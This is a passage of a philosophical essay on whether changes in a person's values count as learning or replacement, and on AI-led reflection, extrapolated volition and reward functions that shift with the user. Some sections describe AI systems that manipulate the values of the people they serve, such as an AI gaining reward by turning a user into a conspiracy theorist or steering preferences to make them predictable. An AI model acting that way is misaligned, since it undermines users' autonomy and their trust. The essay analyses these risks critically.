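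Someone who has experienced both conditions is not necessarily a better judge of them, because her verdict may reflect only the return of her old values. Pettigrew describes someone who logs on to social media at 1 pm, intending to stay for five minutes. Once she is on, she wants to stay for thirty. At 1.31, after logging off, she again thinks that five would have been best. Most people would side with her first and last preferences over the one in the middle, perhaps because she has now tried both. But her last preferences are exactly the same as her first, so she would have condemned the thirty minutes even if she had learned nothing from them.

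If a change can't be undone, there isn't even this kind of judge, since a mother who remembers being childless remembers it as a mother. People who ended up in different conditions would be more convincing if they agreed about something specific. Contented parents and contented non-parents will disagree about which life is better, but if both groups told the woman that the childless life was lonelier after sixty, she would have a reason to believe it that didn't depend on either group's fondness for its own life.

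According to the earlier argument, a person who can foresee which way her opinion will move can't expect the move to be purely learning. This suggests a final check, which counts in favour of a change if nobody could have predicted its direction. But random drift would also pass, because it is unpredictable too, and some obvious cases of learning seem to fail. An adult who signs up for a course on classical music can foresee that she will come to care about it more. She may already believe that the music is very good, because people she trusts have told her. If so, the course needn't change that belief, only her ability to hear what they meant. The check should therefore apply to what she believes about the music's value and not to how strongly she responds to it.

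### Working towards a value one only partly grasps

The music student is what Callard calls an aspirant, someone who works to acquire a value that she so far grasps only in part. *Proleptic Reasons* describes the aspirant as aware that her appreciation is defective and feeling the need to improve it. Her reason for starting is "proleptic", meaning that it is provisional and anticipates something she can't yet see properly. According to Callard, one side of such a reason makes sense to the person now, while only the person she is becoming will fully see the other. The student might go to her first concerts because a friend she admires loves them, while suspecting that her friend already has a better reason to go.

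Callard developed the account partly to answer a puzzle she adapts from Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, acquiring it doesn't seem to be her own doing. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) calls the first kind of change self-cultivation, in which a person becomes a more coherent version of who she already was. For example, someone who already values her health might join a gym so that she will come to enjoy exercise.

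Callard thinks the puzzle arises from assuming that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. In her view, the later self sets the standard, and the aspirant "looks up to that self" and tries to understand her rather than design her. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, because a music student's present desires and half-formed ideas cause her progress. But whether those ideas were right depends on what someone who fully appreciated the music would say about them. This is a stronger form of deference than Pettigrew's, in which the later self's values are only one part of an average, because the present self is trying to reach the later self's view.

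Callard's account also offers an alternative to the picture of one self taking another's place, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "Replacement Model" and associates with Paul and Ullmann-Margalit. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, she rejects the assumption that deliberation ends in a simple decision to be changed and that the change then unfolds by itself. For Callard, the aspirant holds both the old and the new outlook, imperfectly, for a long time and is in conflict between them. People who become parents "don't walk a cliff", as Thomason writes in another review, also titled *Aspiration*. They imagine having children, read about it and spend time with other people's, and they decide to go ahead somewhere in the middle of this process.

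If that is how the woman came to be considering a child, the sharp contrast between her 4 and the parent's 9 is misleading. She may have spent years trying to see what her friends see in their children, and partly succeeded. She would have some evidence of her own about whether she was learning, because at each stage she could ask whether she had found what she vaguely expected or had just got used to something.

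But a novice in a cult can have the same experience. He admires the older members, struggles with doctrines he only half understands, and feels that he is gradually coming to see. His effort makes the change largely his own work, but it doesn't show that there was anything to see. Callard describes aspiration as a form of learning, and learning requires something to be learned. So her account explains how a person could come to know a value she once lacked, but the novice can't use it to determine whether he is doing so.

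*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, accepts that Callard is describing a real phenomenon but finds her theory of it baffling. It objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. This seems a fair worry about the music student. If she enjoys what she can already hear and wants more of it, that may be all the reason she needs, and much of what looks like aspiration might be ordinary curiosity.

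The account doesn't cover changes that a person never sought. Saul was persecuting Christians when he was converted on the road to Damascus, and he wasn't trying to understand the values he would hold as an apostle. Pettigrew mentions people whose values change when they learn that they are seriously ill, perhaps from the shock, or perhaps because they now see a society built around healthy people from the outside. The second explanation sounds like learning, though these people didn't aspire to it. Callard says that parents, teachers and lovers typically can't transform a person who doesn't take part in the process. This is probably true of most education, but illness can change people's values without their participation. Likewise, if the woman is content without children and has never tried to see what parents see, she has no proleptic reason to have a child, however much she might learn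 from having one.

### Whether an unsought change can still be one's own

Kant held that a person is autonomous only if her preferences come from her own will. Most later theories count her as autonomous even if her upbringing and friends shaped her preferences, as long as she would endorse those preferences on reflection. On such a theory, the patient or the accidental parent could make the new values her own by endorsing them.

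Pettigrew replies, as he does to the appeal to higher-order preferences, that a person's endorsement of her preferences may change along with them. The theory therefore has to specify when she must endorse them. If she must do so while she has them, an addict who approves of his addiction will count as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If she must do so beforehand, many people who have been through a transformative experience won't count as autonomous. Pettigrew, for example, doesn't now endorse the values he would have as an adoptive father. Paul and Sunstein found the same difficulty in the test for nudges, where the change may also have produced the approval.

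It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of her selves. Suppose the social media user installs an app that will log her off after five minutes. Many theorists think that taking away an option someone would have chosen reduces her autonomy, and the app does this to her 1.05 self. But if autonomy belongs to the whole person, she may just have planned her afternoon well. The same question arises, with much more at stake, about the document that binds the older Pyotr. Pettigrew sets out these problems without claiming to solve them.

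In his paper on nudges, Pettigrew accepts that if later endorsement is enough for autonomy, even nudging him into parenthood wouldn't violate his autonomy. He thinks the wrong is instead in letting a government, or anyone else with great power over people's lives, decide what they will value. That seems plausible, and it also suggests that whether a change of values is autonomous doesn't settle whether it is learning. A conscript may learn a great deal about war that nobody had any right to make him learn, and a person may freely train herself into new values without discovering anything.

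### Judgments that change within days

All of these checks assume that a person's values have changed, but someone who answers the same question differently on two occasions may only have wavered. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much moral judgments shift over a few days and how this affects AI systems that learn from them. They asked people to choose which of two imagined kidney patients should get the only available kidney. Participants were given eight facts about each patient, including how many years of life a transplant would add, how long the patient had waited, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes.

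Each session contained 60 such choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered each time so that people wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average.

Participants departed from their usual answer around 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Someone who answered by tossing a coin could depart from her most common answer at most half the time, so 20% is higher than it may look. People changed their answers more often when each patient had several points in their favour. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

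They then trained AI models to predict the answers. When each model was trained on one person's answers, the error rate was up to 0.16 higher for the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. With GPT-2, an older language model, fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, the gap was 0.05. In three of the four sessions tested, predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as the training answers got older. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since even someone with a perfect description of a person's values couldn't reliably predict answers that she gives partly at random.

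Keswani and colleagues can't say why people changed. Many participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a system should probably ignore their later answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should follow those answers. Others kept weighing many facts and changing how much each one counted, perhaps because they hadn't yet formed a view or because they took each case on its own merits. The researchers argue that the changes aren't just noise, because they are linked to how hard people found the choice and how many facts they used. But noise would also produce the first link, because a small random fluctuation is enough to change the answer when two patients seem almost equally deserving.

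Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. That would help, although here too people can invent reasons for a change after the fact. The study also covered only a couple of weeks of hypothetical choices by people who don't allocate kidneys, so it provides little evidence about changes as deep as those that come with parenthood.

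Its design does suggest a useful control, though. A session took about 22 minutes, and few people acquire new values in that time, so how often they contradict themselves within a session is a rough measure of noise. Researchers could use a similar control with prospective parents by asking them what matters to them twice in one week before the birth and again a year after it. Only the part of the later change that exceeded the variation within that week would need to be explained as learning or replacement.

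## Endorsing AI-led reflection whose resulting values are unknown

Suppose a man who enjoys eating meat begins to wonder whether he should, and asks an AI system for help. The system could discuss the question with him for a year, after which he might or might not give up meat. It could instead use a model of his mind to calculate what he would think after such a year, and tell him the result. It could also act on the calculation without waiting for him, for example by no longer ordering meat.

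The risks of AI-led reflection depend on what the AI does. If it only advises a person, he changes gradually, and by the end he no longer judges the process by the values he started with. If it calculates which values he would end up with, he can examine them without going through the reflection, while he still holds his old ones. If it acts on the result of that calculation, he may have to live by values that he has never held and doesn't understand.

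The line between advising and calculating isn't sharp, because telling someone what he would value can change what he values. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes interviews in which people compared their own reports of their values with scores inferred by a language model, and could read the model's reasoning for each score. One participant discovered that she had misread survey questions that the AI had interpreted correctly. But the interviews also changed how participants saw themselves, and 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. Their conviction is weak evidence that it can, since an inaccurate but confidently worded description of their values might have convinced them too.

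*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to lead people through a reflective dialogue that helps them state their preferences. The stated reason is that people often form preferences by reflecting rather than having them beforehand. If so, a different dialogue might have led the same person to different preferences, and an AI that tried to calculate which preferences someone would reach would first have to choose a dialogue.

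### Extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for calculating the result is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains it with the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because your friend would want it if she knew what you know. Yudkowsky extends this to what a person would want if she knew more facts, could consider more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. For example, someone who wants revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. In coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, a powerful AI acts on the extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole.

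Arbital motivates the idea by imagining that the ancient Greeks had to instruct a superintelligence. They might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Although they couldn't have listed today's values, they could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds for the better, and asked the machine to work out where more knowledge and argument would lead them. On this view, people would give such an instruction because they don't know what values will result.

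The proposal also answers the case of the contented lobotomy patient. Arbital considers a pill that makes a person think it right to murder children. Taking the pill wouldn't make it right, just as a pill that changed how many apples you believed were on a table wouldn't change the number of apples. On this theory, what is right for a person is whatever results from extrapolating the mind she has now, not the mind she would have after taking the pill. Extrapolated volition is therefore closer to the view that present values keep their authority, although it sounds like deference to a later self.

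Much then depends on which changes count as extrapolation. Arbital says the process must distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that disrupts the brain, and must do so using conditions the person would endorse. This is the same distinction as the one between learning and replacement, and Arbital doesn't explain how to draw it. Any mistakes in the person's present ideas about valid argument will carry through to the result if the process holds those ideas fixed, but if it can revise them, it could also change the standard that was supposed to constrain it.

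In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a paper on personalised AI advisors, Lang (2025) finds a similar difficulty in letting users choose the rules an advisor uses to decide whether their values have really changed. If the advisor used those rules to approve a change to them, it would give up the authority it had just relied on. Lang concludes that designers must settle some of these rules in advance. That seems right, but it means the user is also trusting the designers.

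### Experiences that the calculation would have to include

Reading about revenge and becoming a parent are very different ways of knowing more. If Paul is right that we can learn some values only by living through an experience, a calculation of what the woman in the running example would value with full knowledge seems bound either to reproduce the experience of parenthood or to leave out something she would need to know.

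A system could estimate from parents' reports how parenthood would change a prospective parent, although Villiger doubts that such an estimate would capture that person's own values. But this works only for experiences that people have already had. Reflection over a very long time, or with far more knowledge than anyone has now, might lead to values that no human has ever held, so there would be no reports to learn from.

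If the system does reproduce the experience, for instance by simulating the woman as a mother, she gains a new attachment along with the new knowledge. The simulated mother rates parenthood at 9, and the system still has to determine how much of the rise from 4 came from learning and how much from attachment. It would also have to decide which experiences to include. A simulated woman who stayed childless would be content too, and one who became a vampire might be more enthusiastic than either. Having a single simulated person live all these lives in turn wouldn't solve the problem, because she would judge the earlier ones by the values she acquired in the later ones.

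It is also an open question whether a simulation detailed enough to reproduce what an experience is like would itself have that experience. If it would, somebody undergoes the reflection, and the calculation no longer spares everyone from it.

### Trusting a process without knowing its result

Paul discusses technologies that change what people want in a 2021 podcast interview, summarised in the Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021). One question in the summary is what informed consent could mean if a technology alters the preferences by which people would decide whether to use it. AI-led reflection is an extreme case, since its purpose is to change people's values.

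People accept some processes without knowing what the result will be. Someone who adds up a long column of figures agrees in advance to accept the total. A mathematician trusts a method of proof before she knows what it will prove, and a government would have no reason to set up an inquiry if it already knew the findings. The Reflection Principle is consistent with this, because a person can expect to learn something without being able to predict what.

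However, the standard of success stays fixed in these cases. A reader can check each line of a proof by rules she accepted before she started, and reading it doesn't change those rules. The facts people inquire into exist whether or not anyone finds them. Reflection on values, by contrast, may change the standard by which a person judges whether she has reflected well. She would then approve of the result partly because the process had made her approve.

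On Arbital's account, the standard would still be fixed, because it depends only on the mind the person has now. This works if that mind has a single extrapolation, but it may have several. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that AI systems could use formal methods of argument to derive the consequences of people's moral judgements. They note that when the initial judgements conflict, there can be several defensible sets of conclusions. If the man believes both that animals matter a great deal and that nobody is obliged to give up ordinary pleasures, he could reason equally well from these beliefs to becoming a vegetarian or to continuing to eat meat.

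If a long calculation ends with 1 = 2, people look for the mistake rather than accept the result. Arbital allows a similar check on values. However confused people are about what is good, they can be fairly sure that it isn't just making as many paperclips as possible. Someone can therefore agree to accept the values that AI-led reflection produces if they fall within certain limits, and treat anything outside those limits as a sign that the process has gone wrong.

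Choosing the limits is difficult. The Greeks might have insisted that no sound reflection could end in contempt for glory in battle, which would have excluded much of what later people think they have learned. Limits on the process seem safer than limits on the output. For example, the man could say beforehand that he won't accept a result that depended on lies or on keeping him exhausted. He can state these conditions without knowing what values he will end up with, and an observer could check them without sharing those values. The conditions wouldn't guarantee that he had learned anything, but his advance consent would no longer be unconditional.

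### When reflection is worth the risk

Suppose the man values going on as he is at 3. If reflection taught him something about what matters, he would value that at 10. If it only replaced his values, he would value that at −5. Let *p* be his credence that it would be learning. Then:

- Not reflecting: 3
- Reflecting: 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

Reflecting is worth more than 3 if *p* is above 8/15, or about 0.53.

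His present self assigns all three numbers. The 10 measures how much he now wants his mistakes corrected, whatever they turn out to be, and not how much he likes the new values, since he doesn't yet know what they are. The 10 is a rough value at best, and the threshold changes with it. If he valued correction at only 5, *p* would have to be above 0.8, and if he valued it at 15, *p* would only have to be above 0.4.

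The −5 is also only the man's present rating of having his values replaced. A later self with replaced values might well rate the outcome at 10 too, since he would think he had learned something. If the man follows Pettigrew and averages the two ratings, giving his present self a weight of *w*, replacement scores −5*w* + 10(1 − *w*), and the threshold for *p* becomes 1 − 7/(15*w*). The threshold is 8/15 when *w* is 1, as before, and falls to 1/15 when *w* is 0.5. If *w* is below 7/15, reflection is worth choosing even if he is certain that it will only replace his values.

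That is a good reason to count the later self's enthusiasm here only if it comes from learning. The man wants to reflect in order to get something right, and a weighting under which it doesn't matter whether he does leaves out that purpose.

### An AI that can influence the values it serves

An AI that can change the values of the people it acts for may gain by doing so, and so may not be the neutral guide assumed so far. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by extending the usual way of training an AI with rewards. In the usual model, the AI's actions lead from one state of the world to another, and a single reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, and each cognitive state has its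 own reward function, so somebody has to decide which reward function scores which step.

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal if the AI stops. Ordinary Bob scores being shown the theories at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that each step counts as Bob would score it at the time. Then *n* steps of conspiracy theories come to:

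−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2)

This is positive whenever *n* is more than 2, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead should convert him. Yet ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him such things, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracy-theorist Bob wants the opposite, so no policy is best by both reward functions.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. Pyotr's neighbour, for instance, might score a first lesson in respecting peasants at −100 and every later one at +100. So one can't tell from the numbers whether an AI is corrupting someone or educating him.

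Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of choosing the reward function:

| What judges the AI's actions | Why one might choose it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The values the person has at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Her final values | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving of it |
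| Her initial values | The AI seems to gain nothing by changing her | It can lock in old values, or make her miserable for the sake of an abandoned goal |
| The values she would have come to hold without the AI | Her values can still develop | The AI can't help her do better than that, and it may still influence her |
| Her values at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | This rules out influence | Often the AI may do nothing at all |
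| Her values at the next step only | The AI can't plan to change her | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI becomes less useful |
| One set of values chosen as correct | If the choice is right, so is the target | Someone has to make the choice, and acting on those values may lead her away from them |
| All the values she might come to hold, each of which must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction | No possible self is worse off by its own standards | Often only inaction qualifies |

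Several of these are familiar. Pettigrew rejected judging each moment by the values of that moment because, under that rule, Aneri would join the police too easily. Paul's lobotomy example showed the mistake in relying on final values. An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit shows the problem with initial values most clearly. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his AI assistant encourages him to become one, he will come to dislike it and score every further step at −10. An assistant that went by his initial values would still keep him writing for ever.

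Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal that chooses one set of values as correct. They don't object to this if the choice is a good one, but their mathematics can't determine which values to choose. They also consider only cognitive states that a person could reach, and grant that the states people aspire to may not be among them. A fully informed version of the man may be one of these unreachable states, in which case an AI that acted on that version's values would be serving a person he will never become.

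The last rule in the table is the safest, but it allows little. In the running example, if doing nothing means that the woman stays childless, an AI may not steer her towards having a child, because her present self rates having a child at 4 and staying childless at 6. The rule forbids this however strongly she would approve once she was a parent, and whether or not she would have learned something.

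These results come from very simple examples and prove only that each rule can fail, not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people often give acceptable help to friends whose values are changing, without any theory of what would be best.

### Limiting the influence instead of choosing the values

*Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule requiring every possible self to agree would often recommend inaction. Since AI will influence people's preferences anyway, the paper proposes letting a system pursue a person's estimated well-being within five constraints. The system must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants and her deeper commitments. Looking back at the end, she must endorse what happened. The system must limit how far it moves her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. It must not make her factual beliefs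 less accurate. And when its estimate of what she wants is uncertain, it should keep her options open.

Requiring endorsement has the same weakness as any later approval. The limit on influence is supposed to make up for this, but it does not distinguish learning from replacement. *Constructive Alignment* measures influence by summing the distance of her preferences from a baseline over time, so a shift of size 0.1 that lasts for 100 steps counts as much toward the limit as a shift of size 1 that lasts for ten. A lesson she remembers all her life could count for more than a brief obsession. A second limit is meant to restrict how fast her preferences change, but as the paper states it, it restricts their distance from the baseline at every moment, and so rules out any large change, however gradual.

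The choice of baseline can lessen this problem. The paper suggests that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teacher. It also acknowledges that not intervening is a poor baseline for people whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Still, reflection that goes well beyond what any tutor could teach has no obvious baseline.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather give AI a role than a set of values to maximise. They separate informed preferences, which a person would have if she knew more or thought harder, from genuine changes of value through drift, an act of will or transformation. An AI could aim at informed preferences, but they hold that a person's preferences after a genuine change are no more informed or rational than her old ones. This division seems too simple for transformative experiences, which fall on both sides of it.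 A new parent, for example, has both learned something and come to care about different things.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that a general-purpose AI should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants. When the options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets her values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating her, and it takes other people's values into account. This sensibly describes how an AI should advise the woman about having a child. It is less helpful for an AI that acts on calculated values, because a good assistant would presumably refuse to act on values that the person doesn't hold and can't follow. The ideal also depends on distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable growth, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave for society to work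 out.

Lang's more detailed version of such an adviser would model both the user as he is and the person he hopes to become, and give advice meant to help him become that person. Suppose the user has resolved to be a vegetarian, but when the adviser reminds him of this one evening, he says he no longer cares about it. The adviser may have misunderstood him, he may really have changed his mind, or he may just have a passing craving for meat. He can never outgrow his resolution if the adviser always holds him to it, but an adviser that always accepts what he says will indulge every excuse. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

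Lang proposes that the advisor and the man reason together, each giving the other reasons. The advisor would ask what has changed, and would want a fuller explanation for a change that was sudden, large and poorly motivated. If the man felt he had betrayed himself, that would suggest weakness of will, though Lang warns that it isn't proof. Huckleberry Finn, for example, felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, even though he was right to do it. Where the evidence is unclear, the advisor should wait before changing its model.

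This is a promising way to tell a change of mind from an excuse, but it doesn't distinguish learning from having one's values replaced. Lang asks the user to justify only the claim that his values have changed, not the new values themselves, so a convert to a cult could easily pass. Lang expects honest self-examination to wear away bad values over time. This may be true of many people, but he doesn't show it.

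### What safeguards cost

The most natural precaution is to take small, reversible steps, as Ullmann-Margalit recommended for big decisions. A related idea, found in the summary of Paul's podcast interview, is to choose whatever lets the game continue. But small steps can add up to a large change that no one has approved as a whole. If an AI raised the woman's rating of parenthood by 0.25 a month, it would go from 4 to 9 in twenty months, and she might not object to any single month's change. She could guard against this by comparing each stage with her original values as well as with the previous month's. The more strictly she did so, though, the less she could learn that her original values didn't already allow for.

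A veto for the present self works best when the AI calculates the result before anybody changes. The man then sees his output values with his old standards intact, which someone who has actually reflected for a year can't do. The threshold example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose he has a check that results pass with probability 0.9 if they come from learning and 0.3 if they come from replacement, and that he can reject a result that fails and stay at 3. The value of starting the process becomes:

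0.9*p* × 10 + 0.3(1 − *p*) × (−5) + [0.1*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*)] × 3 = 8.7*p* + 0.6

This exceeds 3 if *p* is above about 0.28. Without the check, *p* would have to be above 8/15, or about 0.53. The threshold would also stay at 8/15 if learning and replacement were equally likely to pass the check, as they may be when the check is only whether the later self approves.

A veto helps less as the output becomes harder to understand. If the man can't follow his output values, he has to judge them by a summary and depend on whoever wrote it. If he rejects everything he can't follow, he avoids strange replacements but also misses strange discoveries, and he ends up at 3 every time. A veto is most useful against results he can recognise as terrible.

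He could also have the AI run the reflection several times, with different starting arguments or in a different order. Agreement between the runs would be some evidence of learning, as it is when people reach the same values by different routes. But runs of the same model, or of models with similar training, may agree because they share a bias. If the runs disagreed, he would need another way to choose between them, since more than one result might be reasonable.

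The most demanding safeguard requires the AI to justify the output of the reflection in terms the person already understands. This excludes any justification that relies on concepts he lacks, such as an argument about counterpoint if he has never studied music. It also protects him less than it seems to, because a persuasive system may be able to find reasons for almost anything. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) collects some of the evidence. In one trial, GPT-4, by now an old model, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about its audience. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

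Most people would welcome the second result, the reverse of what happened to Bob, because they know independently that the theories are false. When the output is beyond present understanding, nobody has such independent knowledge, and the fact that an AI's reasons convinced the man is little evidence of whether they were good.

A record of accurate predictions wouldn't settle it either, if the AI both predicts and advises. Tomašev and colleagues mention the worry that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. An advisor that predicted the man would give up meat could make itself right by spending a year steering him towards vegetables. Predictions would be better evidence if one system made them and another gave the advice without knowing them.

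### Reflection by a whole society

A person who agrees to reflect takes the risk mainly for himself, but a society that agrees also takes it for members who refused, for children, and for people not yet born. Its members will also disagree about the probability *p* that the process is learning. Suppose everyone accepts the payoffs of 3, 10 and −5, but 60% of people put *p* at 0.6 and the other 40% put it at 0.3. The majority value reflection at 4 and would vote for it. The minority value it at −0.5, which brings the average to 2.2, less than the 3 from not reflecting. Voting and averaging therefore give opposite results, even if we generously assume that everyone's numbers are on the same scale.

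Giving each person a veto would protect the minority, but in a large society someone will object to almost anything. Such a veto would be the rule that every possible self must agree, applied to millions of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour many AI systems serving different purposes, each bound by standards that the people affected have agreed on. They reject aligning one powerful AI with humanity's combined preferences. Lang likewise thinks that many personal advisors would be less dangerous than a single central one.

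Separate advisors can still hold a whole society back, as the model by Tomašev and colleagues illustrates. It represents a person's values as a point *V*, the AI's picture of them as *M*, and the values that would best fit current conditions as *E*. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of neighbours, the rules for each step are:

- Change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)
- Change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

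Here λ is how quickly the AI updates its picture of the person, α is how strongly it pulls her towards that picture, and *w* (not the weight of the present self) is how quickly she learns from her surroundings. If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, then under these rules her values end up trailing *E* by (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, a person without an AI would be 0.1 behind the world. An AI with a pull of 0.3 and an update rate of 0.05 would leave her 0.7 behind, because it keeps pulling her towards an outdated picture of herself. If it updated at 0.3, she would be 0.2 behind. In the model, people's trust in their AI depends on how well it matches their values, so they may go on relying on it while both fall further behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and conclude that AI should adapt as people's values change.

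The model assumes that some set of values is best for the conditions at any time and that people benefit by moving towards it, which makes fitting in look like learning. Under an oppressive government, the values that best fit conditions might be obedience and silence, and someone slow to adopt them would deserve admiration. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims and that resisting such processes may sometimes be a moral necessity. Their result is a warning about lock-in but doesn't show that faster change would be better.

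It is also harder for a society than for an individual to check the result. If the man becomes a vegetarian, his friends who still eat meat can tell him whether he has become wiser or just more self-righteous. But nobody will be outside the process to judge the change if everyone reflects with the same AI. Giving people separate advisors may not prevent this, since *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that generative AI has improved individual creative work while making different people's work more alike. Within a few decades most people will have grown up with the new values, and a veto that relied on remembering the old ones would no longer have much force.

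One way to keep a comparison group is to let some communities reflect with AI while others wait, and to let people move between them. This would be slow, and if those who reflected really were learning, those who waited would live longer with their mistakes. It might also fail if the communities that went first became powerful enough to impose their values on the rest. But the people who waited could ask the others for their reasons and see how they lived before deciding whether to follow them.
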